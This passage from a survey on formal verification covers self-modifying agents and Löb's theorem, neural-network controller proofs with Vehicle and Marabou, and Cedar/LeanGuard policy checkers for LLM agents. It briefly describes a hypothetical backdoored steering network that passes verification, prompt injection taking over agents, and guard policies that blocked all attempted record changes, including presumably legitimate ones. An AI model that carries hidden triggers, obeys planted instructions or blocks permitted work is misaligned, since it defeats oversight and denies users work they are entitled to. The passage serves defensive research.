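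One main difficulty was that the verifier has to run whatever suggester the agent currently has, but CakeML had no verified way to run a program supplied while another was already running. The team worked around this by inserting the suggester's code into the agent's. Myreen, Tan and colleagues, including Kumar, later added a verified way to do this, an operation called Eval, to CakeML. The other main difficulty was the size of the suggester's proofs, each of which had to include a copy of Botworld, the utility function and the machinery of model polymorphism, all written in inner HOL. The 2015 software's running time grew faster than the number of definitions. Kumar and Fallenstein had begun a replacement that would take as many of the definitions as possible as axioms, which is faster but adds to what users must trust.

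They judged that a self-improving Botworld agent looked possible but would take more effort than they had expected. They estimated 4 person-years, on top of the more than 25 that had already gone into the prerequisites. That is a lot of work for a single robot in a toy grid world. The estimate dates from 2017 and assumes that people write the proofs.

According to their slides, Kumar and Fallenstein kept the project narrow because they thought proofs about AI in general were premature while its specifications were still unclear. They expected formal methods to help immediately only with reflective reasoning, and their closing list of needs for formal methods in AI begins with specifications. In Botworld, a designer can define "this robot is not destroyed" exactly because the whole world is a data structure, but nobody had a comparable definition for an AI outside Botworld.

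### Changes that need no trust in future proofs

Other designs for self-modifying systems avoid Löb's theorem by weakening the proof requirement. Bak's 2015 draft *Strongly-normalising agents* replaces provability with possession of a proof. Agents use a dependently typed language in which every program terminates, and an agent accepts a proposition only if it holds a term of the matching type. If it learns that another agent has such a term, it can check the term and adopt it. A successor must keep everything its predecessor accepted and score at least as high as its predecessor on the predecessor's own measure of value.

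This works for proofs that already exist. But one of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's four requirements is that an agent which believes "for every x, I can prove φ(x)" should also be able to believe "for every x, φ(x)", and the agent can't inspect all those proofs one by one. This matters most when an agent reflects on its own values, but Bak's section on that topic contains only a reminder to explain why a type of all types causes trouble and to introduce a hierarchy of *universes*, in which each universe of types belongs to a larger one. Such a hierarchy would probably bring back numbered levels like those in descending trust.

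Milawa is a working theorem prover that can replace its entire proof checker. According to Fallenstein and Kumar, it requires a proof that the old checker could prove every sentence the new one could. The new checker's proofs may be much shorter, but it can't prove anything new. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the proof doesn't have to show that the old checker's theorems are *true*. Anyone who relied on the old checker has the same reasons to rely on the new one. Magnus Myreen and Jared Davis later proved Milawa sound down to the machine code that runs it.

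The benefit of such a change is mainly speed. Fallenstein and Kumar cite a 1995 survey in which John Harrison found no evidence that this kind of reflection had ever made an impractical proof technique practical, although some of the speed-ups were large. They suggest that a version of HOL built on their theorem could accept any new checker that provably accepts only true statements, whether or not the old checker could have proved those statements.

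emberian's *svenvs*, a one-developer project from 2026, makes the same distinction between faster and stronger checkers. The repository contains HOL4 proofs about a self-modifying system. The developer reports having proved that the system can safely optimise its proof checker, but leaves as an open assumption that it can safely adopt a stronger logic, citing Löb's theorem and `LCA`.

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) applies a rule like Milawa's to a programming language. An *interpreter* is a program that runs other programs. In a *reflective tower*, the user's program is at level 0, its interpreter is at level 1, that interpreter's own interpreter is at level 2, and so on. A program can change how its own interpreter works. Such languages date from the 1980s and became notorious because almost nothing about a program stays provable if it can redefine what its own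 instructions mean.

Amin puts a gate between levels. Anyone, including a language model, may propose a change, but the proposal must come with a proof that Lean's kernel accepts. In the main example, the proof must show that the change is a *conservative extension*, meaning roughly that it adds new behaviour and leaves existing behaviour alone. One proposal treats expressions that begin with a number, which ordinarily have no meaning, as multiplication. The gate admits it, and afterwards `(2 3 4)` evaluates to 24 and `(+ 1 2)` is still 3. Another proposal would double every numerical result, turning `(+ 1 2)` into 6. No proof of conservative extension exists for this change, so the gate refuses it.

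Each gate's rule is stored one level up, and a program can change that rule too, but only with a proof that the next gate accepts. Lean's kernel stays outside the tower. No level has to prove that the logic checking it is sound, so the examples avoid the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem. Amin still lists the theory of repeated reflection as an open question.

A conservative extension also preserves mistakes. If the original interpreter gives the wrong answer for some program, correcting it changes existing behaviour, so a gate with this rule will reject the correction just as it rejected the doubling. The developers of a self-modifying AI would face the same difficulty if they found an error in its original goal.

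## Specifications for a neural network controller in Vehicle and Agda

In all the cases so far, people could read the program and reason about it line by line. Most current AI systems are neural networks, which do arithmetic with up to billions of numbers, called *weights*, that training has adjusted. Nobody chose the weights individually or can identify a goal by reading them.

Vehicle is a specification language for systems that contain a neural network. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Vehicle* with the example of a car that must stay on a straight road in a crosswind. A network steers the car, and a proof in Agda shows that the car never leaves the road. The proof assumes one fact about the network, which a separate solver establishes outside Agda.

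### Why a trained network resists ordinary proof

A proof about ordinary code follows the structure of the code. In a verified linear search, for instance, the programmer attaches an invariant to the loop. A neural network's structure, however, is the same for almost every task. Each *neuron* multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. This function is often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and returns 0 for all others. The neurons form layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs.

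The code that runs the network is short and fairly easy to verify, but the same code would run a network that recognised handwriting. Everything specific to steering is in the weights, and no weight stands for the road or the wind. A programmer therefore has nowhere to attach a statement such as "at this point, the car is heading back to the centre". Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, describe networks as *sub-symbolic*, meaning that they have no parts whose meaning people can reason about.

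The other obstacle is size, because proof assistants use a lot of memory to represent even small networks. In 2022, recent work in Coq had covered networks of 10 or 20 neurons. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in a later paper also titled *Vehicle*, report that the largest network verified purely inside a proof assistant had a few hundred neurons.

### How a network verifier works

Specialised solvers do much better. The user gives a network f, a condition P on its inputs and a condition Q on its outputs, and the verifier decides whether

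∀x. P(x) → Q(f(x))

It does this by searching for a counterexample, as the SMT solvers behind Dafny and Verus do. The oldest benchmark is a collision-avoidance network for aircraft. It takes five measurements, such as the distance to another aircraft, and returns one of five pieces of advice. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the benchmark's properties, which is that the network doesn't advise "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

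Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two neurons h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), and the output h₁ + h₂. Suppose the user wants to know whether the output can exceed 1. If x is positive, only h₁ is on, so the output is x. If x is negative, only h₂ is on, so the output is −x. The output is linear in x in both cases, and standard methods quickly show that it cannot exceed 1.

Verification can be slow because there are so many cases. Each ReLU neuron can be on or off, so n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations. For 300 neurons, 2ⁿ is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Marabou, the solver that Vehicle uses, began as a new implementation of an earlier procedure called Reluplex, according to *Marabou 2.0* (2024). Solvers of this kind are designed to rule out most combinations without examining each one, but they can still take hours or days on a large network.

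Other verifiers save time by tracking only the range of each neuron. In the example, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to show that the output stays at or below 1, because it ignores that the two neurons are never on together. A verifier like this never approves a false property but may fail to prove a true one. Some tools start with ranges and split into cases only where the ranges are too loose.

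An annual competition compares these tools on shared benchmarks. Eight teams entered in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the next round. The best solvers have verified some properties of networks with up to millions of neurons. *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents* (Daggitt, 2025) describes the progress more modestly, as progress on linear specifications of small to medium-sized networks.

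### A car in a crosswind

The car comes from *The use of a formal simulator*, a 1990 paper by Robert Boyer, Milton Green and J Moore. They wrote an ordinary control program and proved two theorems about it. The simulated vehicle never gets more than three units off course, and it returns to course if the wind holds steady for at least four sampling intervals. Daggitt and colleagues replaced the program with a neural network and proved a version of the first theorem.

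The road is 6 metres wide. The model records only the car's distance from the centre line, its sideways velocity, the wind speed and the latest sensor reading. With one step per second, each step updates them as follows:

```text
new wind     = wind + shift
new position = position + velocity + new wind
new reading  = new position + error
new velocity = velocity + steer(new reading, old reading)
```

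The network is `steer`. It receives the current and previous sensor readings and returns a change in sideways velocity. The theorem says that the position always stays between −3 and 3, under these assumptions:

- The wind speed changes by at most 1 metre per second at each step.
- Each sensor reading is within 0.25 metres of the true position.
- The sideways velocity changes by exactly the amount that the network returns, immediately and without any limit.
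- The car starts at the centre, with no wind and no sideways velocity.
- The car is a single point, and its position matters only once per step.

The steering assumption is the least realistic. The wind speed can rise by 1 metre per second at every step with no upper limit, so after 100 steps it could reach 100 metres per second. The car then stays on the road only because its sideways velocity can reach about 100 metres per second in the other direction.

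To prove the theorem, Daggitt and colleagues needed one fact about the network. For any current reading x and previous reading y between −3.25 and 3.25,

|steer(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25

The expression 2x − y equals x + (x − y), which is the car's next position if it repeats its last movement. The condition therefore requires the network's change to bring this projected position within 1.25 metres of the centre. If the last two readings were y = 0.5 and x = 1, the projected position is 1.5, and the network must return a change between −2.75 and −0.25.

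### From metres to solver queries

In Vehicle, with some names changed, the condition looks like this:

```text
type Readings = Tensor Real [2]    -- current reading, then previous

@network
steer : Readings -> Tensor Real [1]

scale : Readings -> Readings
scale r = foreach i . (r ! i + 4) / 8

nearRoad : Readings -> Bool
nearRoad r = forall i . -3.25 <= r ! i <= 3.25

pullsBack : Readings -> Bool
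pullsBack r =
  -1.25 < steer (scale r) ! 0 + 2 * (r ! 0) - r ! 1 < 1.25

@property
safe : Bool
safe = forall r . nearRoad r => pullsBack r
```

The expression `r ! 0` is the first entry of `r`. The `@network` line gives the network's type, and the user supplies a file with the weights later. The function `scale` converts a reading between −4 and 4 metres into a number between 0 and 1, because networks learn best from inputs in a standard range.

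A network trained only on examples seldom satisfies a condition like this everywhere, so Vehicle can also turn the specification into a penalty for use in training. The requirement a ≤ b, for instance, could become the penalty max(0, a − b), which is zero when the requirement holds and grows as the violation gets worse. Training with the penalty helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the finished network satisfies the condition, so the user still has to verify it. Two commands, adapted here from Vehicle's *Exporting to Agda*, verify the network and write the result to an Agda file:

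```text
vehicle verify --specification car.vcl --network steer:steer.onnx \
               --verifier Marabou --cache result
vehicle export --target Agda --cache result --output Car.agda
```

For the first command, Vehicle rewrites the condition in terms of the numbers that the network receives. Call them a and b, so that x = 8a − 4 and y = 8b − 4, and call the network's output z. The limits of ±3.25 metres become 0.09375 and 0.90625, and the expression inside the absolute value becomes z + 16a − 8b − 4. The condition fails if this is at least 1.25 or at most −1.25, which gives Marabou two queries. Within those limits on a and b, can the network produce

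16a − 8b + z ≥ 5.25, or

16a − 8b + z ≤ 2.75?

If Marabou finds that neither query has a solution, the condition holds. If it finds a solution, Vehicle converts it back to metres so that the user can see which readings violate the condition. Daggitt (2026) shows the two queries in the slides *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems* and remarks that nobody wants to write such queries by hand. Daggitt and colleagues chose Marabou because each query combines inputs and outputs in a single inequality, which the range-based verifiers of 2022 couldn't handle.

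The network in the 2022 proof has three layers and more than 20,000 neurons, which Daggitt and colleagues admit is far more than the problem needs. The formula y − 2x, which steers the projected position exactly to the centre, would satisfy the condition without a network.

### What Agda receives

The exported Agda file declares `steer` as a *postulate*, a function with a type but no definition. It states `safe` as a theorem whose "proof" is a call to Vehicle, which looks up the stored result. Vehicle also stores a fingerprint of the network file, so the Agda proof stops working if somebody retrains the network. Agda users may recheck a file several times a minute, and because the result is stored, they don't have to wait for Marabou each time.

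Daggitt and colleagues later extended Vehicle to Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and the industrial prover Imandra, and proved the car safe in all of them. The network's property is an axiom in Rocq, while in Isabelle/HOL it is an assumption within a *locale*, a named set of assumptions that a user could later replace with proofs. The Isabelle/HOL and Imandra versions don't check the network's fingerprint, so anyone who retrains the network has to remember to verify it again.

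The full proof has two halves:

safe(steer)

∀f. safe(f) → the car with controller f stays on the road

Marabou establishes the first half of the proof, and the proof assistant checks the second. The second half is about every possible controller, so it doesn't depend on how the network works or how many neurons it has. The trusted base now includes Marabou and Vehicle as well as Agda's kernel. Solvers have begun to produce proofs that a proof assistant could check, and Imandra has a verified checker for them, but Vehicle doesn't use these proofs yet.

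### The induction

Agda proves the second half by induction on the sequence of wind shifts and sensor errors. One way to carry out the argument uses two invariants. The first is that the car is on the road. The second concerns its projected position,

position + velocity + wind

which is where the car will be at the next step if the wind doesn't change. The invariant is that this is less than 2 metres from the centre. Both hold at the start, when everything is zero.

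In one step, the wind shifts by at most 1, so the new position is less than 2 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre, and the car is still on the road. The new sensor reading is at most 0.25 metres off, so it lies within ±3.25, as does the previous one. The condition on the network therefore applies, and the network steers so that the projected position *according to the sensors* is within 1.25 metres of the centre.

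The true projected position can differ from this because of sensor errors. The formula 2x − y doubles the current reading and subtracts the previous one, so the errors contribute at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. The new projected position is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.75 = 2 metres from the centre, so the second invariant still holds. The same argument then applies to every later step.

This also explains the numbers in the specification. The limit of 3.25 is the edge of the road plus the sensor error, and 1.25 is what remains of the 3 metres after subtracting 1 for the wind and 0.75 for the sensor. This leaves no slack, so if the sensor could be off by 0.3 metres, the same calculation would give 1.25 + 0.9 + 1 = 3.15, which is more than 3, and the proof would fail.

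Most automated tools for such systems instead calculate the set of positions the car could reach after one step, then after two, and so on. This needs no invariant, but it gives guarantees only for a limited time. Daggitt and colleagues report that such proofs rarely cover more than a few hundred steps.

The theorem is weaker than it may sound because it omits Boyer, Green and Moore's second result. Suppose a network always steers so that the projected position is 1.2 metres to the other side of the centre. The car would zigzag across the road forever, even with no wind and a perfect sensor, yet the network would satisfy the condition because 1.2 is less than 1.25. To rule this out, the specification would also need to require that the car settle down in steady wind.

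### The embedding gap

People think about the car in metres, but the network receives scaled numbers with no units. Daggitt and colleagues use the term *embedding gap* for the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about the two. It differs from the specification gap because it can cause problems even when everybody agrees on the specification in metres.

Without a tool such as Vehicle, developers write the specification three times, once each for training, the solver and the proof assistant, and then have to judge by eye whether the versions agree. Solver queries can also be very long. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of robustness for an image classifier, the requirement that small changes to an image cause only small changes to the output. This takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines in the standard query format.

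An automatic translation can also contain mistakes. Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda that Vehicle's translations for training and for Marabou are correct, but they didn't verify all of the export to proof assistants. In 2026 they judged the risk of a mismatch there to be low, but the Rocq file printed in their paper that year has one in the function that scales the readings. A missing pair of brackets turns (x + 4) / 8 into x + 4 / 8, which equals x + 0.5.

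With that definition, a reading of 3.25 metres becomes 3.75 instead of 0.90625. The axiom in the file therefore describes the network's behaviour on inputs from −2.75 to 3.75, but Marabou checked only inputs from 0.09375 to 0.90625. A safety proof that used the file as printed would be about a car that passes the wrong numbers to its network. Rocq couldn't detect the mistake because it has no copy of the network to compare with the axiom. The Agda file has the brackets in the right place.

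The gap is much wider for a camera, because a car's vision system receives a list of pixel values and nobody has a formula that says which lists show a pedestrian. Researchers usually specify robustness around the images in a training set instead. A network can meet that specification and still misclassify a pedestrian who looks different from those in the set.

### Real numbers and floating point

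The proofs about the car also treat the network as a function on exact numbers. Computers use *floating-point* numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so results often have to be rounded. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, so a program that adds 16,777,216 to 1 and then subtracts it returns 0 instead of 1. Networks often run with 16 bits or fewer, where the rounding is coarser.

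Numerical errors can invalidate a verified result. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden et al., 2026) cites Jia and Rinard (2020), who exploited such errors to find counterexamples to properties that a verifier had approved. It also cites Szász and colleagues (2025), who argue that a verifier can be sound for the exact network but unsound for the one that runs.

In the car example, the numbers add up to exactly 3 metres, so a rounding error that pushed the network slightly past its limit could in theory put the car past the edge. An easy remedy would be to verify a limit of 1.2 instead of 1.25, which leaves 5 centimetres for rounding, but someone would then have to prove that the rounding errors stay below that. How best to include rounding in the verification itself is still an open problem, according to Daggitt and colleagues.

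### Networks in Lean and Rocq

TorchLean brings the network into the proof assistant. Users define and train networks in Lean 4, in a style close to that of the machine-learning library PyTorch. The type of each array includes its shape, so Lean rejects a network whose layers have incompatible shapes. The same definition can use exact real numbers for proofs, 32-bit floating-point numbers for execution, or ranges for verification. Users can therefore state precisely how the exact and floating-point versions of a network differ.

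George and colleagues were also concerned about conversions between file formats. A developer usually exports a trained network to another format before verifying it, and the exported version may differ from the one that runs, for example in how it handles the edges of an image. The verifier's result would then be correct for the exported version but might not hold for the network that runs. In TorchLean, execution and verification use the same description of the network. An outside solver can still do the difficult computation, but Lean checks the solver's certificate against that description. The fast code that runs on graphics processors remains part of the trusted base.

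Daggitt and colleagues kept the network outside the proof assistant and used Rocq for a harder physical problem, a medical device that gives doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. The network has five inputs (the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight), two hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, and one output, the dose. The proof is about 1,200 lines long and shows that the drug concentration never exceeds a safe limit, even between fixed time steps. They believe it is the first such result for a continuous system with a neural controller in a general-purpose proof assistant.

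The model treats the body as a single compartment in which the concentration rises to a peak after a dose and then decays exponentially. The network must ensure that the current concentration plus the peak the new dose would produce on its own does not exceed the limit. This is sufficient because doses in the model are far enough apart that the effect of every earlier dose is already falling when the next one arrives.

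The theorem rules out overdoses but not underdoses, so a device that never gave any drug would satisfy it. The exported properties also don't quite meet the premise of the Rocq theorem, which requires a network that never exceeds the limit. Marabou has limited support for strict inequalities, so Daggitt and colleagues had to adapt the condition. In the exported file, every dose is greater than zero, and doses must be below 0.001 when the concentration is within 1% of the limit of 30. A patient at exactly 30 would still receive a tiny dose and exceed the limit by less than 0.00005, which is medically irrelevant.

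### Proofs that use a network's inner workings

Marabou checks what a network does on a region of inputs, but not how the network does it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to make proofs shorter by first working out how a network does its task. They trained 151 small, single-layer *transformers*, the type of network behind language models, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

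Gross and colleagues found that the models assign more *attention* to larger numbers, meaning that those numbers have more influence on the output. The attention increases by a factor of about 3.4 each time a number goes up by 1. The models then copy the number with the most attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

The simplest way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on every input. A shorter proof uses the fact that the attention mechanism takes a weighted average. It requires checking only inputs with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other), and the results bound what happens on the rest. Even shorter proofs use more of the explanation of how the model works and replace parts of the model with simpler approximations.

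| Method | Operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use simpler approximations | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second method needs about 4 million times less computation than the first and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Reducing the computation further lowers it much more, because the explanation of the model is incomplete. A proof has to cover the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. In practice, the omitted parts look like random noise and mostly cancel out, but nobody can prove that they do. Some of the short proofs guarantee an accuracy of only 0.0003%, much worse than guessing. Gross and colleagues see the buildup of such errors from one part of a model to the next as a key challenge for the method.

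Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) have since continued this line of work. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats it mainly as a way to test explanations of networks, because a more faithful explanation gives a shorter proof or a tighter bound. This may be its most practical use.

### Language models and learned goals

None of these methods comes close to proving that a large language model is safe. Testing every input is infeasible, since a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments has about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of ten fragments. Solvers such as Marabou struggle with far smaller networks, and the compact proofs lose much of their strength even on a single layer. TorchLean includes exact definitions of the attention mechanism that language models use, which lets people prove that a faster implementation computes the same function. Such proofs are useful, but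 they don't limit what a trained model will write.

Faster solvers wouldn't be enough, because a solver needs a condition to check. Daggitt and colleagues say that Vehicle can't easily be applied to language or vision because these fields lack clear criteria for correctness. The car's specification defines safety as an inequality about two sensor readings, but nobody has written a comparable formula for "this answer doesn't mislead the user".

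A theorem about a network's behaviour on stated inputs also differs from a theorem about the network's goal. A saboteur could train a steering network to keep the car near the centre when the readings are between −3.25 and 3.25, and to drive into the ditch otherwise. This network would pass Marabou's check, and the Agda proof would apply to it. The car would be safe as long as the wind and the sensor stayed within their limits. If the sensor once gave a reading of 4, the network would steer the car off the road, as it was trained to do.

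The proof is valuable because it doesn't depend on the network's aims. It covers every controller that satisfies the condition, including the saboteur's, so nobody needs to know what aims training produced. This works when people can specify every situation the system will meet and the acceptable behaviour in each. They can do that for a point on a straight road, but not for an assistant that answers questions on any subject.

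A proof about a model's aims would have to use its inner workings. The compact proofs do this, but only to establish the model's accuracy, which is an average. A guarantee of 95.3% allows nearly 790,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs, and a model with a hidden goal might need only one of them. To prove that a model has no such goal, researchers would first need to define formally what it means for a set of weights to pursue a goal, and that definition would have its own specification gap.

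## Rules for the actions of language-model agents in Cedar and Lean

A language model only produces text. It can spend money or delete a file because another program reads that text and carries out any *tool call* in it, such as "purchase six toner cartridges". A model with tools is called an *agent*. Developers can use a checker to refuse any tool call that breaks a stated rule, without proving anything about the model itself. They then don't have to define what it means for a network's weights to pursue a goal.

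Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a checker of this kind. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends treating the model as untrusted, because models don't reliably distinguish commands from data and an attacker can plant instructions in what the agent reads. The design resembles Fallenstein and Soares's untrusted suggester and simple verifier, except that the model doesn't have to attach a proof to each action. AWS writes the rules in Cedar, its open-source language for deciding who may do what.

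### From a tool call to a request

The checker turns each tool call into a request with four parts. For an agent that buys office supplies, they might be:

| Part | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Who is acting? | The agent `buyer` |
| Action | What does it want to do? | `purchase` |
| Resource | What does the action apply to? | The product `toner-12` |
| Context | What else is relevant? | The total is $480 |

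A Cedar policy set consists of rules that permit or forbid requests. The office might use these two:

```cedar
permit (
  principal == Agent::"buyer",
  action == Action::"purchase",
  resource in Catalogue::"office"
) when { context.total <= 500 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"purchase", resource)
when { context.total > 500 };
```

The first rule lets the agent buy anything in the office catalogue for up to $500. The second forbids everyone, human or machine, from making a purchase above $500. No rule currently permits larger purchases, but the second rule will still block them if a colleague later adds a `permit` rule that would allow them.

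### The theorems about Cedar

Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, describe how AWS defined the language in Lean. With some simplification, the part that makes the decision is:

```lean
let forbids := satisfied .forbid rules request data
let permits := satisfied .permit rules request data
if forbids.isEmpty && !permits.isEmpty then .allow else .deny
```

The first two lines collect the `forbid` and `permit` rules that apply to the request. The third allows the request only if at least one `permit` rule applies and no `forbid` rule does. AWS proved seven properties of its Lean definitions, including these four:

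- **Default deny.** If no `permit` rule applies, Cedar denies the request.
- **Forbid overrides permit.** If any `forbid` rule applies, Cedar denies the request.
- **Order independence.** Reordering or repeating the rules doesn't change the decision.
- **Validation soundness.** If Cedar's validator accepts a rule, evaluating the rule never causes a type error, such as comparing a number with a name.

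The other three are that Cedar allows a request only if a `permit` rule applies to it, that it can safely skip rules irrelevant to a request, and that its functions always finish.

The first two properties follow almost immediately from the definition. Validation soundness was the hardest to prove, and the validator accounts for 4,686 of the 5,714 lines of proof. The validator compares each rule with a *schema*, a list of the actions, kinds of entity and attributes that the application uses. Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error, so without the validator, a misspelt attribute could silently disable a `forbid` rule.

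Work on these proofs exposed four bugs in the validator, one of which could make it run forever. According to *Cedar* (2024), which introduced the language, writing the formal definition had already revealed other subtle bugs.

### A spending limit and a bad purchase

These theorems can be used to prove that, under the purchasing policy, Cedar denies every purchase above $500, no matter who makes it or which `permit` rules are added later.

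Suppose a request has the action `purchase` and a total of more than 500. The schema requires every purchase request to include a whole-number total, and the validator has accepted the `forbid` rule. Validation soundness guarantees that the comparison `context.total > 500` can't fail with a type error, so it evaluates to true. The `forbid` rule therefore applies, and Cedar denies the request because `forbid` overrides `permit`.

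The argument depends on the schema. If a request could arrive without a total, both rules would cause errors and Cedar would ignore them. Cedar would still deny the request by default, but a later `permit` rule that didn't mention the total could allow the purchase.

Suppose the agent orders $480 worth of toner for a printer that the office threw away last month. The toner is in the catalogue and the total is below $500, so Cedar allows the purchase. It would also allow the same order every day, and after ten days the office would have spent $4,800 on toner it can't use. Every theorem would still hold. The office wanted an agent that spends money sensibly, but the policy only limits the size of each order.

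The proof also concerns the number in the request. Somebody has to make sure that this number is what the shop will charge.

### A tested link to the production code

AWS's customers run a Rust implementation that is separate from the Lean definitions. It has 15,693 lines of code, compared with 1,673 for the Lean model. AWS considered compiling the Lean version to C, but few programmers know Lean, it lacks many useful libraries, and the generated C code would have been hard to debug. Tools for proving Rust code correct weren't yet good enough.

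Disselkoen and colleagues instead use *verification-guided development*. They prove properties of the Lean model, then test whether the Rust code behaves the same way. Every day, a program generates millions of random policies, requests and data, runs both versions on them and compares the results. For parts of Cedar with no Lean model, such as the parser that reads policies, they test properties of the Rust code directly. These tests had found 21 bugs by 2024. In one case, the two versions gave different lengths for the same string, and AWS dropped the string-length feature because it confused users.

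Random tests never produced an input that revealed a bug in the Rust version of `in`, the operation that the purchasing policy uses to check whether a product belongs to the catalogue. AWS has fixed the bug, but it shows why a theorem about the Lean model may not hold for the program that makes the decisions. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) describes a system that generates its enforcement code from the specification and proves that the two correspond, but its policy language can express less than Cedar.

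### Questions that a solver can answer

The theorems above hold for all Cedar policies. Users also want to check properties of their own policies, but few will write Lean proofs. Cedar therefore has a *symbolic compiler*, which translates policies into formulas for an SMT solver. Cedar has no loops, which helps keep its policies simple enough for this kind of analysis.

To check the spending limit, a user could use the solver to search for a purchase request with a total above 500 that the policy allows. If no such request exists, the limit holds. The solver can also compare two versions of a policy by searching for a request that one allows and the other denies.

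In an example from AWS, a policy permits bulk discounts unless the order contains limited-edition products. Somebody changes the exception to "unless the order contains limited-edition products *and* exceeds 200 units". This narrows the exception, so the policy now permits a discount on 73 limited-edition items that it would have refused before. The analysis reports the new version as more permissive, even though the added condition makes it look stricter.

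It also finds rules that can never apply, such as one that requires a customer to be in both the Gold and Platinum tiers. It finds rules that always apply and `permit` rules that a `forbid` rule completely overrides. A solver can recognise these signs of a mistake without knowing what the author wanted. The analysis would not detect that the office typed a limit of $500 when it meant $50.

### Cedar in AgentCore

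Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's platform for running agents. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), AgentCore's policy feature left preview on 3 March 2026. Agents reach their tools through a gateway, which blocks every call unless a policy permits it. The tool's arguments go into the context of the Cedar request. The gateway also works out which tools the policies would always deny and leaves them off the list the agent sees.

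Some facts in a request are more trustworthy than others. In AWS's discount example, the customer's tier comes from a login token that the model can't alter, while the order quantity comes from the model's own tool call. A policy can limit the quantity, but it can't verify whether the customer asked for that many.

Administrators can describe a policy in English and have a language model draft it in Cedar. AgentCore generates a schema from the tool descriptions, and the validator checks that the draft mentions only tools and arguments that exist. The solver then looks for rules that allow everything, allow nothing or contain impossible conditions. Any errors go back to the model for another attempt. These checks can't show that the draft matches what the administrator intended, so a person still has to read it.

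Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, tried a similar method on a policy of 88 rules for agents that handle medical records. Earlier researchers had hand-coded 23 of them. Mondl and colleagues had one model draft Cedar policies, checked the drafts with Cedar's tools, and had another model judge whether they matched the English rules. They then replayed recorded agent runs from MedAgentBench, a benchmark with no safety policy of its own.

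The new policies covered more of the 88 rules than the hand-coded version. On ordinary tasks with the benchmark's default tools, they blocked all 89 runs in which the agent tried to change a record, as a single rule forbidding all changes would have done. Many of those changes were presumably part of the task. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before it changes anything. Mondl and colleagues measured how much of the policy they enforced, but not how much useful work the agents could still do.

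### Rules about earlier actions

The repeated toner orders get through because Cedar evaluates each request separately. Around the end of July 2026, AWS released an extension called Dogwood, whose rules can refer to the agent's earlier actions. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), a rule can check whether something happened within a period, count how often it happened, or add up a series of amounts. With a weekly cap of $1,000, the office could stop the third toner order, which would bring the total to $1,440. The cap should count orders when the agent requests them, not when the shop confirms them, because an agent can make several requests at once.

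AgentCore supports Dogwood, but Cedar's solver can't analyse the new conditions. A user who writes a weekly cap therefore can't use the solver to check whether the cap holds for every possible sequence of orders.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) offers proofs for rules of this kind. Both its policies and its checker are written in Lean 4. The rules can require that something was true at the previous relevant event, was true at some earlier time, or has stayed true since a particular event. For example, an agent may exchange an order only after the customer has confirmed that exact exchange, and it may use each confirmation only once.

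LeanGuard allows a call exactly when

(some permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no forbid holds) ∧ (no check caused an error)

Cedar treats the last condition differently, because it ignores a rule that causes an error. In LeanGuard, missing evidence always leads to a denial. Sankar and colleagues defined the meaning of their rules separately, in a Lean library for temporal logic, and proved that the checker's decision matches that meaning for every possible history. The theorem is about the code that makes the decisions, so LeanGuard doesn't need the random testing that Cedar uses to check that its two versions agree. Lean checks the proofs once, when somebody builds the policy, not at every call.

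Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard with five Qwen models on two benchmarks. In τ²-bench, agents serve simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a phone company. DTap tests *prompt injection*, in which an attacker uses instructions to try to take over the agent.

| Result | No guard | LeanGuard with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench: tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| τ²-bench: runs that a model judged to break the rules | 9.7% | 6.5% |
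| DTap: direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| DTap: ordinary tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

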